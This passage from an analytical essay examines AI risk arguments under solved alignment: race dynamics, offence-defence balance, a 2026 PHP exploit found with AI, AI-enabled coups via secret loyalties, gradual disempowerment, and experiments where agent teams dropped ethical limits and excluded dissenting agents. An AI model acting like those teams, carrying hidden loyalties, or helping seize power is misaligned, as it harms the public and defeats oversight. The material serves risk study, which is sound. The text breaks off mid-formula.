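Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because states in it deploy even though they expect a loss. Suppose the follower gets nothing, deployment lowers a state's payoff by 1, ruin lowers it by 10, and the AI has an 80% chance of being aligned. States then race once V passes 1.25, although deployment is worth its risk only when V is above 3.75. If ruin lowers the payoff by 100 instead, states still race once V passes 1.25, but deployment is worth its risk only when V is above 26.25.

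Fear of a careless rival makes the race worse. If a state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%, it expects that leading would both win the prize and reduce the chance of ruin. If ruin counts as a loss of 10, the smallest prize for which the state would deploy falls from 1.25 to zero. A developer that keeps a safety discovery secret could therefore have another reason to hurry.

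The cancellation assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy anyway, leaving the chance of ruin unchanged. If both wait, neither faces that risk. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misalignment would exceed the leader's potential gain, but replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, firms already in a race can see each other's progress and slow down together, and a high enough shared danger rules out racing. They find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems.

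*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes that racing is rational at all. According to the paper, supporters of racing see the choice between racing and holding back as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to both racing.

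They argue that these payoffs are wrong. Racing also raises risks for the winner, including AI takeover and a preventive attack by a frightened rival, and the first state to build AGI may not gain the power to dominate the others. If these points lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, holding back becomes the best response to a rival that holds back, though racing is still the best response to one that races. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against a rival that was certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and think cooperation and deterrence can change what a rival does.

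In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. Pairs who had both played unsafe were more likely to keep doing so. The results suggest that unsafe play can sustain itself, though a laboratory game can't show how governments would act when the stakes are real.

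### What developers did in 2026

AI companies asked for restraint in 2026 while they continued to compete. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the most advanced development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to build the tools needed for such a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms from new competitors.

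On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work. The companies' behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would welcome a rule that bound everyone but loses by holding back alone. Their behaviour would also fit if they support restraint in public because they do not expect to have to practise it.

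Still, developers do make some sacrifices for safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious rivals. A forum post, *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, says that cautious companies may turn down very profitable contracts on safety grounds, citing Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense. The post considers this a weakness because the lost revenue leaves the cautious company with less to invest.

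A developer willing to give up a fixed amount of usefulness for safety can get more safety as methods improve. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this tradeoff, but warns that developers do not always choose safety measures by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Customers can also make safety profitable, as airline passengers do, but they are less likely to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

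### If alignment costs nothing

The argument that competition will cancel gains in safety has three main premises. The first is that developers gain by getting ahead of their rivals, which is a claim about incentives. The second is that they can get ahead by giving up safety, which is true only while safety holds them back. The third is that nothing stops them, which depends on institutions. The mathematical results will hold in their models whatever anyone discovers, but a discovery can change the world so that the models no longer describe it.

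If the alignment tax t in the modified version of *Racing to the Precipice* were zero, cutting safety would not improve a team's score, so even five teams with maximum enmity would choose complete safety. If alignment improved the product, for example because customers preferred systems that reliably followed instructions, competition would lead teams to adopt it faster. If alignment were certain, π would be 1 and the ruin term would be zero. The suicide region would then disappear, because no state would deploy AI if it expected to lose by doing so. In Tan's model, a 99% chance of alignment would not remove this region if the loss from ruin were 100. States would still race at a value of about 1.01, although deployment would be worth its risk only above about 2.02.

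The technical verdict on the claim that racing will produce catastrophically misaligned AI is "defeated" if alignment is reliable and puts developers at no competitive disadvantage. The verdict is "weakened" if the disadvantage is small, since some developers may still leave alignment out to get ahead. The more modest claim that competition can cancel part of a safety gain survives any discovery that still lets developers trade safety for performance. The argument in *A Climb to Armageddon* is "defeated" if an alignment solution makes failure no longer certain, but partial progress does not refute it.

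Solving alignment could make states more likely to race. Fear of losing control of their own AI is one of the main reasons for them to hold back, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on this reason. Without that fear, racing would seem less risky to states, and the danger would come from what the winner did with its AI.

A political discovery could work even if alignment remained expensive. In Gan's model, a common rule that sets a slower pace removes most of the danger, but if only one company adopts that pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. For political discoveries, the verdict on the competition argument is "defeated" if a rule binds every serious competitor, including those abroad, and "weakened" if it leaves some free to race.

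## Whether attack stays easier than defence

The first developer to build a perfectly aligned system still has to decide who may use it. The system does what its users intend, so a user who intends an attack gets a more capable weapon. Whether this could lead to a catastrophe depends largely on the offence-defence balance, because attackers will achieve little if their attacks are easy to prevent or withstand.

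Developers who have solved alignment could make a system that always tries to refuse harmful requests, but the system would still have to recognise them. A request to find the weak points in a program might come from its owner or from a thief. Großmann cites a model by Mattsson and colleagues (2026) in which an AI cannot tell honest users from malicious ones, so any advice that fully helps the honest users also helps the malicious ones.

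Großmann also imagines a system writing a secure chat application under orders not to attack any software. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and avoids the faulty function. It has obeyed its orders, but the odd workaround may show a careful reader where the flaw is. Filters outside the model have the limits that Ball and colleagues proved. If a developer publishes a model's weights, users can also retrain it, and Großmann cites Dev and colleagues (2026), who found that removing safety training from such models is fairly easy.

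### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has not yet drawn a black ball because it has been lucky, not because it has had good policy.

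Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that a bomb would need materials so hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Governments could not have removed all the glass and metal, and they could not have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people at today's population.

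The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- Limited policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
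- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if misuse of AI were not an existential risk. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

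A black ball could be a weapon that anyone can make, or a technology that rewards whichever state attacks first. In the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines, so each had reason to fear retaliation. An easy way to track submarines might have removed that fear. An AI system that found such a method for a navy would be aligned with the navy's wishes.

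Like the market prediction, the hypothesis is conditional, since it allows for institutions that would prevent the disaster. But it also predicts that research will eventually produce a particular kind of technology. Popper's argument gives us reason to distrust that prediction, because it is a claim about the content of future knowledge.

### Deutsch's reply

Deutsch told Walker that he disagrees with both Bostrom's argument and his conclusion. In Bostrom's urn, drawing a white ball doesn't change the number of black ones. Deutsch thinks each white ball reduces that number, because knowledge makes people more resilient, and fundamental knowledge can protect them even from dangers nobody has identified. He therefore thinks slowing research would make destruction more likely, and he calls Bostrom's proposals a recipe for totalitarianism.

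A small calculation shows what Bostrom and Deutsch disagree about. Suppose each draw has a 0.1% chance of being a black ball. After 1,000 draws, the chance of having drawn one is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If each draw also makes the next one 0.5% less likely to be black, the chance of ever drawing one never exceeds about 18%. But if new discoveries create dangers as fast as they remove them, the chance after 1,000 draws is about 63% again. Neither Bostrom nor Deutsch can know which case is closer to the truth, because it depends on what people will discover.

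A single technology can also serve both attack and defence. The astronomer Carl Sagan argued against developing ways to deflect asteroids, because somebody could use them to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Deutsch thinks people should develop them faster. Deutsch's answer seems right if a few responsible agencies control the spacecraft, but less convincing for a technology that anyone could use at home.

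History does not settle whether attack stays easier than defence. Deutsch says that no civilisation has ever perished from creating too much scientific knowledge. Bostrom agrees that none seems to have destroyed itself with its own inventions. But an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Bostrom also says that European ships and weapons were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. Deutsch could reply that those peoples needed more knowledge, but the knowledge that protected the Europeans did not protect the people they attacked.

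Deutsch also argues that although a few people may work on destroying civilisation, many more could work on countermeasures. He admits that too few people work on them now, for example against artificial pandemics. Having more defenders is a clear advantage only if they can protect every target, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

### A thousand attackers

If n attackers act independently and each has a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

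1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attackers | Each one's chance | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 63% |

A defence that makes each attack ten times less likely to succeed is very valuable, but its benefit disappears if AI also makes ten times as many people able to attack. The risk also accumulates over time, so defenders have to keep improving to hold the long-run risk down. If the same thousand people each try once a year with a 0.01% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten years is about 63%.

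Reducing the number of attackers helps a good deal in the table, but Bostrom expects less from it. He suggests that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon will be. Devastating civilisation might take one attacker or 100,000. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each of the five powers of ten in that range, halving the number of attackers changes the outcome in only about 6% of cases.

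Defenders can also make each successful attack less damaging. In the table's first row, the expected number of successful attacks is one. If society could absorb four successful attacks, so that catastrophe required a fifth, the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.4% instead of 63%. The 0.4% figure depends heavily on the attackers being independent. Once one attacker publishes a method that works, others can copy it, so the first success makes a fifth much more likely.

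### When more effort favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens as both sides invest more. The question suits AI because the same tools let attackers and defenders search for far more software flaws than before. In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds D of them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is

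A × (1 − D/N)

where neither A nor D can exceed N. If there are 100 flaws and both sides make the same effort, the attacker gets:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender both put more effort into searching a large program for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two seldom find the same ones. As their effort keeps growing, the advantage shifts to the defender, who eventually finds every flaw. Even an attacker with ten times the defender's budget would then find none that the defender had missed.

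Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A small defending army has to leave gaps along a border, and the attacker can concentrate its forces on one of them, but a large enough army can cover the whole border. The pattern appears if defenders can hold any point they fully cover, enough investment lets them cover every point, and an attack that fails everywhere achieves nothing.

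Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time. On average, two of ten missiles get through, and 20 of 100 do. Larger arsenals on both sides therefore help the attacker. Firing two interceptors at each missile would let only four of the 100 through, but the interceptors would probably get in each other's way if the ship fired too many.

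The software model leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence would win decisively in the long run if defenders could find most flaws faster than new ones appear. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to find the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner.

In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it. If defenders find all 100 flaws but fix only 90 before attackers use them, an attacker who also finds all 100 can still use ten. Faster fixes would reduce that number, but more searching would not, because the defenders have already found every flaw.

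### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Slow repair was a large part of the trouble with PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a way to take over computers that ran PHP. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a group then worked in secret for roughly ten weeks, changing about 200 files and writing more than 10,000 lines of new code.

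News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the patch, when their reference numbers appeared on forums and Calif published a video of its own attack by mistake. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempts came on 17 October, four days before the patch, and that mass activity began shortly after the patch. The leaks Pearlman describes came three days after the first attempts, so either the flaws had leaked earlier or somebody else had found them. A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

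The damage seems to have been small. By 30 October, Whittaker had reported that defenders had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. Website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, had taken services offline on 21 October. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that these shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small amount of damage is not enough to decide this, because successful precautions would also have kept it small.

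Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did. Calif's ten-week lead over the first known attempts supports this, and AI also helped defenders test their repairs. But bugs that maintainers could reasonably ignore in 2024 had become dangerous two years later because AI made them exploitable. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox*, concludes that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. That is a commentator's reading of one incident, but it fits the history of these bugs. It also matters for Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction, because finding every flaw doesn't protect defenders who cannot repair them in time.

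One incident can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. A proper comparison would count attacks that AI prevented as well as those it made possible, but prevented attacks leave few traces.

### Patching software and protecting bodies

Defenders have an advantage in software that they lack in biology, because copying a finished patch to another computer costs almost nothing. Even so, many servers still run outdated versions of PHP, and some devices never receive updates. To protect people from a new disease, researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people who may refuse it. Meanwhile, a contagious disease can spread from a single release.

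Garfinkel and Dafoe mention attacks with pathogens only as a subject for future work. Their conditions suggest that defence is harder against such attacks, because a defender who relied on vaccines would have to cover every dangerous disease, including ones that do not exist yet.

But defences can also work outside the body. Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. Bostrom also favours quicker detection of outbreaks, background checks in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone else. If such measures became cheap and widespread, the balance could move towards defence without any change in human biology. Attack probably has a greater advantage in biology than in software at present, but that advantage depends partly on the current state of medicine and public health.

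*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a forum post, goes further and argues that technologies have no necessary balance of their own. It argues that how states respond to one another matters more, so a defensive weapon such as an anti-ballistic missile can make war more likely. The post makes a partial exception for AI and especially for biotechnology, where it describes speeding up some defences as very promising. This seems sensible, because deterrence does little to stop the few people who would accept their own destruction.

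### Removing dangerous skills from a model

Developers can also try to keep dangerous skills out of a model, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. A missing skill may be harder to restore than a willingness to help. Dev and colleagues found it easier to remove safety training from published models than to increase the models' biological capabilities.

Hacking ability is difficult to remove from a model because it draws on much the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Großmann cites a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) that found a trade-off among removing harmful capabilities, avoiding needless refusals and keeping a model useful. A model that is worse at hacking may also be less useful to defenders, who need similar skills to test their own systems.

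If the developer publishes the model's weights, users can try to train the missing skills back in. Attackers can also always use a different model. Leaving the material out of training may still stop some unskilled people and delay others, and a delay helps if defenders use the time to make repairs.

### The final balance and the delay before it

Two general reasons often given for why attack should win both have limits. The first is that an attacker needs only one gap while a defender has to close them all, but Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows that this advantage lasts only while gaps remain. The second is that destroying things is easier than building them, but an attacker usually has to get past a defence first, and that can be much harder than setting it up. For example, adding one bit to an encryption key takes the user almost no extra computation and doubles the number of keys that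 a thief without a shortcut has to try.

There is no equally general reason to expect defence to win. In his essay *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok found it reassuring that deaths from conflict show no long-run trend. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that these deaths do not measure the balance. They also depend on how often people choose to attack, so attack could become easier while deaths stayed the same.

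Whether attack or defence ends up easier therefore depends on the technology, and discoveries can reverse the balance. A more durable worry is that defences will arrive too late. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers a dangerous technique and closing when protection becomes affordable. People often can't design a specific defence until they know the attack, and then they need time to build and distribute it. Total exposure depends on how many vulnerabilities open and how long each lasts. If AI doubles the number and halves the duration, exposure stays the same.

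Bostrom proposes speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that more defences are ready before the weapons they counter. He acknowledges that this is not enough if protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attack still has the advantage once technology is fully mature.

The argument that misuse of aligned AI will lead to catastrophe has four main premises:

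1. AI will give many people the ability to cause mass harm.
2. Some of them will want to use it.
3. For at least one such ability, attack will be cheaper than defence for long enough to matter.
4. Nobody will stop the attackers in time.

The premise about ability extends a present trend. The premise about motives has good evidence, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. The premise about cost mostly reflects how little we know now, and the last premise depends on institutions.

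None of these premises assumes that AI disobeys anyone, so the argument would still hold if alignment were solved. It would be weaker if every developer used the solution to make systems refuse dangerous requests, though the systems would still have trouble telling attackers from defenders. If a cheap defence against one technology reached everyone, the argument would no longer apply to that technology, but others might remain dangerous. The discovery of an easy new form of attack would strengthen the argument.

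No single new defence would refute the narrower claim that some attacks will come before the defences against them. Discoveries that shorten repairs or protect people from attacks nobody has thought of would weaken it. Neither version of the claim implies that the damage would be existential, since that would take a weapon far more destructive than the PHP flaws.

The verdict for political discoveries is "weakened", because governments could restrict access to the most dangerous tools, require companies to install patches, and agree on ways to make a first strike less attractive. But to defeat the argument by politics alone, they would have to stop almost every attacker, including people whom no punishment would deter. Bostrom thinks this could require constant surveillance of everyone. A government with aligned AI could use the same surveillance against its opponents.

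## Harm from AI that does what its owners want

Three arguments about AI risk assume that developers have solved alignment, so that no system ever refuses its owner. The danger then comes from what owners order, from institutions that stop needing people, or from the combined actions of many obedient systems. Governments have always needed people to crush their opponents, and people, unlike these systems, sometimes refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

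### Rulers who no longer need willing helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Dictators still depend on soldiers and officials, who can strike, desert or leak the plan. If AI systems can do their jobs, a ruler can manage without them.

Suppose a plot needs 50 people in key posts, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do is

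0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

If obedient AI systems fill 45 of the posts, only five people are left who might refuse, and the chance that none of them does rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice, people don't decide independently, because they are more willing to join a coup they expect to succeed. A plot can also survive some refusals. Even so, replacing people who might refuse with obedient AI systems can only help the plotters.

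Davidson and colleagues describe three ways to get this kind of obedience. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with systems that answer to the leader alone. Someone with control over an AI company's training runs could give its systems a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on to later models they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan and hack better than anyone who might stop them.

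Better alignment makes all of this easier. A plotter who relies on unreliable AI may end up handing the country to the machines. Suppose that ruling is worth 1 to the plotter, that losing control to the AI costs 4, and that the AI hands over power with probability p. The attempt is then worth

p − 4(1 − p)

The plotter's expected gain is positive only if p is above 80%. It is -0.5 at 70% and 0.95 at 99%, so research that raised p from 70% to 99% would make the gamble worth taking.

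A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that if AI systems took over a country on someone's instructions and then handed that person the power, this would be good evidence that alignment was working. The commenter also thinks that anyone who attempted a coup with less reliable systems would make it much easier for the AI to seize power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it with the takeover and could not easily use other people to keep it in check.

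The narrow definition of alignment doesn't specify what developers should aim for. They could aim for systems that obey an owner only within the law, and if alignment were solved, this would be as achievable as plain obedience. If a general ordered such systems to surround parliament, every copy would refuse, as people refused the Soviet plotters. Davidson and colleagues recommend training systems to refuse to help with coups and auditing them for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most capable systems, so that no group gets too far ahead.

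Law-abiding AI systems also have weaknesses. Whoever controls the training can remove the restriction unless someone else can check. The law may also be unclear when it matters most, such as after a president has declared an emergency but before the courts have ruled on it. A leader who controls the legislature can change the law to permit an order before giving it.

The argument does not depend on present ignorance about alignment. The claim that rulers need helpers is about incentives, the claim that AI could replace those helpers extends a trend, and given history, there is little doubt that somebody would try. The verdict for a technical discovery that makes AI reliably obedient is therefore "strengthened". The verdict for a way for outsiders to verify whom a system obeys is "weakened", but only if it is adopted, and the leaders who would have to adopt it are also the people best placed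 to plan a coup. The political verdict is also "weakened", because constitutional limits on who may command such systems would make a coup harder, though someone would still have to enforce those limits against the most powerful people in the country.

A coup is an existential catastrophe only if the resulting regime is close to permanent and controls most of the world. Past dictatorships have ended because the ruler died, the army mutinied or a foreign rival won. Obedient AI would mostly rule out mutiny, and a ruler could leave it instructions to carry out after their death. It would do less to remove foreign rivals, who may have obedient AI too.

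### Institutions that no longer need people

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on people.

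Companies pay people because they need their work, and the wages make those people customers whom other companies want to please. Culture has so far depended on people to produce ideas and pass them on. A state needs its citizens' taxes, their service as soldiers and officials, and enough of their consent to avoid constant unrest. If AI did the work, wrote most of what people read and staffed the army, each of these reasons to respond to what people want would weaken.

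Taxes are the simplest example of this change. If taxes on wages supply 80% of a government's revenue, a general strike that halves wages costs the government 40% of its revenue, and it has to negotiate. If the government instead raised most of its revenue from AI companies and only 4% from wages, the same strike would cost it 2%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on what their citizens earn.

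They also argue that the losses reinforce each other. For instance, companies that no longer need workers can pay for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can persuade people that handing over more decisions is wise. They think the loss could plausibly end in extinction, because it would be global and permanent and because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources. No step requires an AI to disobey its owner; a system that cuts its owner's wage bill, for example, is doing what its owner wants.

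*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That progress is an observed trend, which discoveries or politics could break. For example, if AI put a large share of voters out of work, those voters might force a halt while governments still needed them.

The interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested to David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, that if people own the AI systems, the profits will flow back to them and make them richer than ever. Duvenaud thought it was a great idea to try to set up ownership protections of this kind. However, people would have to rely on these protections more than they rely on property today, because a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to keep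 enforcing their claim to them. People who own nothing would depend on the state's generosity.

The most serious objection is that people with aligned advisers would foresee their loss of power and prevent it. In an online discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter doubted the scenario was plausible if developers could align each system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost. Ministers, board members and shareholders do not want to lose their power. Before reorganising anything important, they could ask an aligned system where the change would lead, and they would choose something else if it predicted that no human would be left in charge. They would not need to coordinate, because each would be protecting their own position.

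In another discussion, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replied that even fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems" in people's favour. Every company's AI adviser might foresee that replacing staff everywhere would leave people powerless, but still recommend that its own company replace staff, because a company that held back alone would lose customers and change almost nothing.

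Sceptics answer that an organisation can compete hard without giving up control. Its AI can run the business exactly as a rival's AI would, and leave people only the decision about what to do with the proceeds. The dispute then depends on whether keeping people in charge reduces an organisation's resources once or keeps reducing them relative to its rivals'. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and only one keeps people in charge. If doing so reduces that group's resources by a tenth once, its share of the total falls from 50% to about 47%. If its resources instead shrink by 2% a year relative to the other group's, its share is about 12% after a century and still falling.

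Deliberating more slowly than an AI could plausibly be a one-time disadvantage for decisions that people make rarely, such as how to spend a fortune. A lasting disadvantage is more plausible for decisions that organisations make all the time. If a board takes a day to discuss a question that a rival settles in seconds using AI, the delay will set it back again on the next question.

A commenter in *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that an AI adviser that follows people's preferences would supply wisdom they lack. Some people would rather not question a cherished belief or think hard about an unpleasant subject, and an obedient adviser would respect that. Developers could build advisers that push people to reflect, but those advisers would be changing the people they were supposed to obey.

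Not everyone has to listen, though. Another commenter borrowed a calculation from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose unaligned AI holds 1% of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future, while people hold 99% and spend a tenth of it that way. The AI then has

1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%

of the influence. That is much more than its share of resources, but people keep the rest. By similar reasoning, if only one person in a hundred followed good advice, human control over the future might shrink a hundredfold without vanishing.

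This reply preserves human control, but only for very few people. Several critics accept that. They expect AI-run companies to go on enriching shareholders, and they ask how those shareholders would lose their purchasing power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the gradual route is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. That may be true, but someone could reasonably hand over decisions and still refuse the bigger step of giving up the ability to take them back.

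Both sides also appeal to the history of kings. Britain's tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, although he has almost no say in how the government spends it. This is good evidence that people can keep formal control for centuries after losing real control. But the history is poor evidence that they lose it quietly, because the kings noticed what was happening. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled abroad after trying to rule against Parliament.

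AI systems aligned to the law can protect people from a sudden coup, but they could also make a slow one harder to resist. An AI adviser that refuses to help a general overthrow the government may also refuse to help citizens unsettle a government that no longer needs them.

If researchers solve alignment, the claim that no human will be left in control is "weakened", because at least some owners will want to keep control and be able to. The claim that most people will lose their influence "survives", because employers can stop needing workers even if every machine obeys. The political verdict on both claims is "defeated" if new institutions give people lasting influence that doesn't depend on their labour, and "weakened" if only some countries have such institutions and those countries fall behind.

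### Outcomes that outlast any one participant

Collective action problems are hard to solve partly because the participants are replaceable. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote ARCHES, based an argument on this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that leads to much the same outcome when any one participant drops out or behaves differently. It is agent-agnostic because you can describe it without knowing who fills each role. For example, if everyone knows that a share will rise from 100 to 110 and one trader refuses to buy it, another will, and the price will go up anyway.

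Critch imagines companies that automate their management, including their boards, and trade more and more with each other. Their production becomes too fast and complicated for people to follow. A company that slows down to let people catch up loses business to faster competitors. Eventually industry uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

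Making one company's system safer changes only one participant, and by definition the process continues without that participant. Solving alignment for everybody changes all the participants at once, which the definition doesn't cover. Christiano objected that if everyone has an AI that does what they want, and they all end up dead, it seems that the AI did not do what they wanted. A commenter in *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks this inference is invalid because people's preferences conflict. Somebody who wants comfort now and safety later may have an assistant that faithfully provides the comfort. The commenter is right about the logic, but few people would knowingly choose comfort if it meant their death, so Christiano's objection is still a reason to think the most extreme outcomes are less likely.

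Two experiments from 2026 tested whether the good behaviour of individual systems carries over to groups. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks in which worse conduct could bring better business results. In ten, the agents advised a client, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. These tasks drew on real cases in which American federal agencies had acted against companies. In the other two, the agents wrote a program to choose news articles from a collection where false stories attracted more views, and a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis when treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

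For the consultancy tasks, another model scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. The software was scored on objective measures, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. The ethics gap was partly due to single agents refusing more often, since a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap on the consultancy tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

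The transcripts suggest two causes. First, managers split the work into narrow jobs, and the agents doing them tended to drop any limit that their instructions left out. Second, agents that saw a problem failed to stop it. In the consultancy, agents that raised ethical concerns got no answer. Their colleagues then left them out of later emails, did the work without them, and sent the client the proposal, which is a small example of Critch's process. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

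A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, closed most of the gap in two of the three settings. The ethics scores here run from 0 to 1:

| Task | Single agents' lead with Opus 4.1 | Single agents' lead with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On news recommendations, single agents and teams both behaved better with the newer model, by the same amount. Shen and colleagues found little or no gap between single agents and teams with OpenAI's GPT models. This is only mildly reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini often failed to follow the instructions for working in one. The study therefore shows that a team can behave worse than its members, but not that teams usually do.

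In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied agents whose only task was to state an opinion. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In the main runs, 50 copies of one model each held one of the two opinions. At every step, the researchers picked a copy at random, told it all the others' opinions and asked which opinion it supported. The copies had no memory of earlier steps.

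One formula described almost all the results. If m runs from −1, when everyone holds opinion B, to 1, when everyone holds opinion A, the chance that a copy chooses A is

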